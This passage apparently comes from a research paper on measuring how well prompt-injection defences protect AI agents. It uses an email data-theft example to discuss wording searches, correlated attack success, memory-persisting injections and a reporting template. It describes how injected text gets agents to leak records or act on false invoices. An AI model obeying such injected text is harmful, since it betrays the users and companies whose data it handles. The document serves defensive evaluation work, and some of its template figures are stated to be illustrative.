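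Harm done through text alone has no comparable answer. The attacker's gain depends on how people react to a false summary, so the evaluator would have to test people as well as the agent. This gap is serious because agents seem especially vulnerable to these attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 41% of the time when they only had to change its answer, but 8% of the time when they had to change something in an application.

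Collins and Reiter could describe an attack by two numbers and test 140 combinations, but no small set of numbers describes the wording of an injection. The evaluator can still fix everything else, including where the text appears, how many emails the attacker sends and which goal they pursue, and then search for the most effective wording. This makes scores comparable, but each score is only a lower bound on what an attacker can do, because the search may miss better wording.

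The assumption of independent attempts is also doubtful. *On Task, Off Track* reports success rates with one attempt and with three, which allows a rough check:

| Model and type of goal in AgentDojo | One attempt | Three attempts | Three attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, incorrect result | 13.7% | 32.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, incorrect result | 5.4% | 10.9% | 15.3% |
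| Kimi K3, AgentDojo's usual goals | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.4% |

Independence is a fair approximation in the first row but a poor one in the last. It can also fail in the other direction. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) finds that a failed injection can leave text in an agent's memory that works in a later session.

In the email example, suppose A always misses 2% of wordings and always catches the rest. An attacker who sent 50 copies of one random wording would expect to get 100 records, instead of the 3,200 expected if each email had an independent 2% chance of getting through. But an attacker who had found a missed wording beforehand would take all 5,000 with a single email. Testing whole campaigns avoids having to assume that the emails are independent. The evaluator sends all 50 emails without resetting the agent's memory, applies the company's response to each alarm, counts the records lost,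 and repeats the campaign many times. This takes more work than testing single emails.

Failures can be correlated across models too. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, or 28%. If the failures had been independent, the share would have been at most about 13%. On roughly nine in ten of the tasks where attacks beat Claude Sonnet 5, they also beat every other agent. A company that uses a second model to check the first therefore shouldn't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

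Finally, a score can become outdated even if the defence doesn't change. The provider may update the model, and attackers get better tools. Kurakin and colleagues found that all the models they tested were much less resistant to more capable attackers. If a new attack reduced A's detection rate from 98% to 90%, the expected loss with sender blocking would rise from 100 to 500 records. B is much less sensitive to such changes. Even if an update reduced obedience from 60% to 5%, an attacker sending 50 emails would still take about nine records, and no update could push the loss above 10.

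The practical response is to save the most damaging attacks, rerun them after every update, and run a full new search at regular intervals. A rerun can show that a defence has become weaker, but not that it is still as strong, because the old attacks may fail against the new model while slightly different ones succeed.

### A reporting template

The template below includes approval requests and running costs, which Narisetty and colleagues recommend reporting. The entries use the email example, with B's limit raised to 120 records. The utility, approval and cost figures are invented for illustration.

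| What to report | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, tools, filter threshold and test date | Model version, tools, record limit and test date |
| Attacker | Knows the defence; 10,000 practice attempts and 50 live emails from one address; named search program and testers | The same |
| Response and time limit | First alarm blocks the sender; losses counted for 30 days | No alarms; losses counted for 30 days |
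| False-alarm rate | 1% of legitimate emails | None |
| Legitimate tasks completed, compared with no defence | 97% without attacks, 95% under attack | 96% without attacks, 70% under attack |
| Approval requests and extra running cost | None; 5% | 2% of tasks; 1% |
| Highest expected loss of records | At least 100 | At most 120 |
| Largest possible loss of records | 5,000 | 120 |
| Highest expected gain from a false invoice | At least $200 | At least $6,000 |
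| Goals not tested | Refunds and deleted files | Refunds and deleted files |
| Full results | Detection rate, obedience rate and payoff for every attack, with the number of runs | The same |
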